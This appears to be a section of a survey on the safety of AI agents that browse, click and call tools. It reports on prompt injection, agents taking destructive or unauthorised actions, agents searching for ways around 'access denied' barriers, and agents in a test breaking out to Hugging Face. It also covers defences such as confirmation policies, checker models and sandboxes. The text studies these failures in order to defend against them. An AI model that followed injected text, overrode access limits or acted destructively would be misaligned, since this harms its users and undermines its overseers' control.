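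The WebGPT paper's concern about a model editing Wikipedia was partly about training. Even if human demonstrators never did this, reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it if the model stumbled on it. The paper argued that the burden of proving safety should rise with a model's capabilities, even during training. It also suggested "tripwire" tests to catch a model early if it exploits its access.

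OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of WebGPT that even following a link can have side effects. Opening a link is supposed only to fetch a page, but a commenter in a forum discussion of WebGPT pointed out that on many sites it can log users out or delete files. WebGPT could not log in to any site, which made such accidents less likely.

WebGPT could act only through its ten commands, but the text it read could still mislead it. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, describes WebGPT as easy to divert from its goal because it did not filter web text. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations made its false answers look more authoritative. Still, a person had to act on a bad answer before it could do much harm.

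Kim and colleagues named a much longer list of risks for agents that click and type. They expected criminals to use such agents for cyberattacks and disinformation, and warned of job losses and prompt injection. They considered "catastrophic runaway chains of events" perhaps the most alarming possibility, especially if agents became widespread in the economy. They called for regulation, and for researchers to discuss how to slow highly disruptive technology if necessary.

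Their experiments tested none of these risks. Their agent worked on simulated pages, where a wrong click led only to a failed attempt. When Zheng and colleagues ran SeeAct on live websites, they noticed that it might take harmful actions, so they checked every action by hand before it ran.

### Prompt injection

A harness gives the model the user's request and a page's content in the same input, so the model has to work out which text is an instruction from the user and which is only something to read. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from a web page, an email or a tool's output as if the user had written it. For example, a review of a blue mug might tell the agent to order ten lamps.

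This can happen to any agent that reads text from outsiders, but the possible harm depends on what the agent can do. WebGPT might have written a misleading answer, while an agent with access to someone's email could forward private messages to a stranger.

Gray Swan, a security company, tests models from several developers against collections of known attacks. Two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, report its results for Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports them for two GPT models. The table shows how often at least one attack succeeded within the given number of attempts.

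| Model | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |

The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier test, and the other rows may also differ in which attacks they used. The tests cover tool use and coding as well as computer use. They also use strong attacks, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would go wrong on ordinary pages.

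The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a more than 99% chance in 100. The measured figure for 100 attempts was 63%, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack much more consistently than others.

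In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

This is some of the best evidence that agents are safer with commands than with a screen. But the two tests probably also differed in their tasks and attacks, so the interface may not explain the whole gap.

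Claude Opus 5, a newer model, did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. A test of this size cannot rule out a true success rate for attacks of about 2% in similar scenarios, or show how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

Few companies publish enough results to compare interfaces. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI reported one test for GPT-5.5, which covered connections to other services, and Google reported none for its Gemini 3 models.

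### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when none of the pages it reads are malicious. Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes clicks in the wrong place. Most of these mistakes only waste a step, but an accidental click on "Send" or "Delete" may be impossible to undo.

Other agents click accurately on something they should have left alone. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 desktop tasks that called for caution. Some requests were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, and others looked harmless until the agent opened the files involved.

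In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder. The folder held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading it and deleted all the files. In another, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. Agents often granted the access without noticing the contradiction.

On average, the models intended to go ahead regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. A language model judged the attempts and agreed with human reviewers on 93.75% of a sample of 48.

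| Model | Intended to go ahead | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% |

Llama, a small model, did the least damage mainly because it was bad at using a computer. This supports Nakano and colleagues' view that more capable models need stronger evidence of safety. Claude and Computer-Use-Preview, which were trained to use computers, were less likely than the other models to go ahead blindly. Prompts that told agents to consider the context or pause before acting reduced the risk, but it remained substantial.

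Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not apply to everyday requests. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. In more recent tests, OpenAI gave agents ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files in email, messaging and sales programs. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%.

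Newer agents still sometimes exceed their authority. In another OpenAI test, agents were supposed to respect barriers such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards.

### Are commands safer?

A typed call is easier to check than a click. If the agent calls `place_order(id='M204', quantity=1)`, the shop's server can check the quantity, the price and the customer's permission before it accepts the order. A click at (905, 610) carries none of this information, so a harness meant to block risky clicks has to work out from the screen what the button does.

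Zhu and Cai argue that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger model that navigates an account visually. The same applies to a laboratory agent that can run only approved procedures.

But a check catches only mistakes that someone has written a rule for, so an order for the wrong mug can still pass. A single command can also do far more than a click. An agent that mistakenly changes customer records through a web page may have to open them one at a time, which gives someone a chance to notice, while one API call might change them all. Zhu and Cai note that even a short call may affect a live system at a bank or hospital.

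An agent restricted to the mouse and keyboard can still run dangerous commands by typing them, unless the harness blocks the terminal. In one of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition, which the disk could not hold. When agents failed to create it through the graphical interface, they turned to disk commands in a terminal, and some left the virtual machine unable to start.

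Injected text can also reach a model through its tools. The model reads MCP tool descriptions, so text from a malicious server can reach it before it calls anything. The result of a call can contain injected text too. Checking the format of a call does not show whether the surrounding text is trustworthy. Zhu and Cai conclude that MCP makes systems easier to connect without making it safe to delegate work to them.

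Commands are therefore safer mainly when they are narrow and the service enforces limits on them. An unrestricted command line has the convenience of typed actions but few of these protections.

### Confirmation prompts and automatic checks

One response is to make the agent ask before it does something important. OpenAI's Operator did this before critical actions, partly because some mistakes are hard to reverse, as the company explained in OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. GPT-6 Astra receives a written policy that lists when it must ask, for example before a purchase. OpenAI measured how often harmful outcomes occurred with and without this policy:

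| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy prevented most of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions but made much less difference to Astra, which already caused fewer problems. It helps only if the model recognises that an action needs approval and someone is available to respond. A person who sees many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

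A second model can check actions instead. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, can refuse certain commands before they run. On OpenAI's internal computer-use safety test, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. OpenAI acknowledges that safety checks sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, got less encouraging results from a different checker. They took OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete and added things it had to leave alone. In one task, the user wanted to clear their YouTube history, so they added visits to other sites, which the agent should leave in the history.

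The instructions stayed the same, and every task still had a safe solution. Claude finished all 45 tasks but broke a safety condition in 17 of them (37.8%). A test of the final result that ignored these conditions would have counted all 45 as successes.

The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro Preview review each action before it ran. Of the 17 unsafe runs, one became safe and another stopped early, but the checker also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. The number of safe completions stayed at 28. The checker correctly judged every sampled action from ordinary OSWorld tasks, but only half of those from the modified tasks. It apparently had trouble spotting the hazards that Claude had missed.

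### Sandboxes and permission lists

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever actions the model outputs. For example, Anthropic notes that an agent cannot leak login credentials that never enter the sandbox. Tight restrictions also let the agent work without asking for approval at every step. Shayegani and colleagues ran their tests in virtual machines, so the agents that damaged a disk did not damage the researchers' own computers.

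However, a sandbox only works if the agent cannot get out of it. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then tightened its isolation and monitoring. A sandbox also makes the agent less useful, because an agent without access to the customer's shop account cannot order the mug.

Permission lists allow some access and withhold the rest. When Anthropic released computer use in 2024, its advice, quoted by the programmer Willison, included a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, and internet access only to the sites a task required. How precisely a list can set limits depends on the interface:

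| Interface | What a list can allow | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-read commands | Searching and opening pages | Misleading text produces a bad answer |
| API calls or MCP tools | Particular operations, with limits on their inputs | A valid call has the wrong product or recipient |
| Command line | Particular programs, folders and network addresses | An allowed program does more than the user intended |
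| Mouse and keyboard | Particular sites or programs | The agent presses the wrong button on an allowed page |

With an API, the customer could let an agent call `search_products` but not `place_order`. An agent that is allowed to use the shop's website through the screen can normally click "Buy" too, unless the harness can recognise and block that button or the shop offers an account that cannot make purchases.

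Someone has to decide on these limits and update them when the work changes. If the list is too short, the agent cannot do anything its designers did not expect, which is the problem Kim and colleagues found in WebGPT and WebShop. A longer list makes the agent more useful, but a mistake or an injected instruction can then do harm in more ways.
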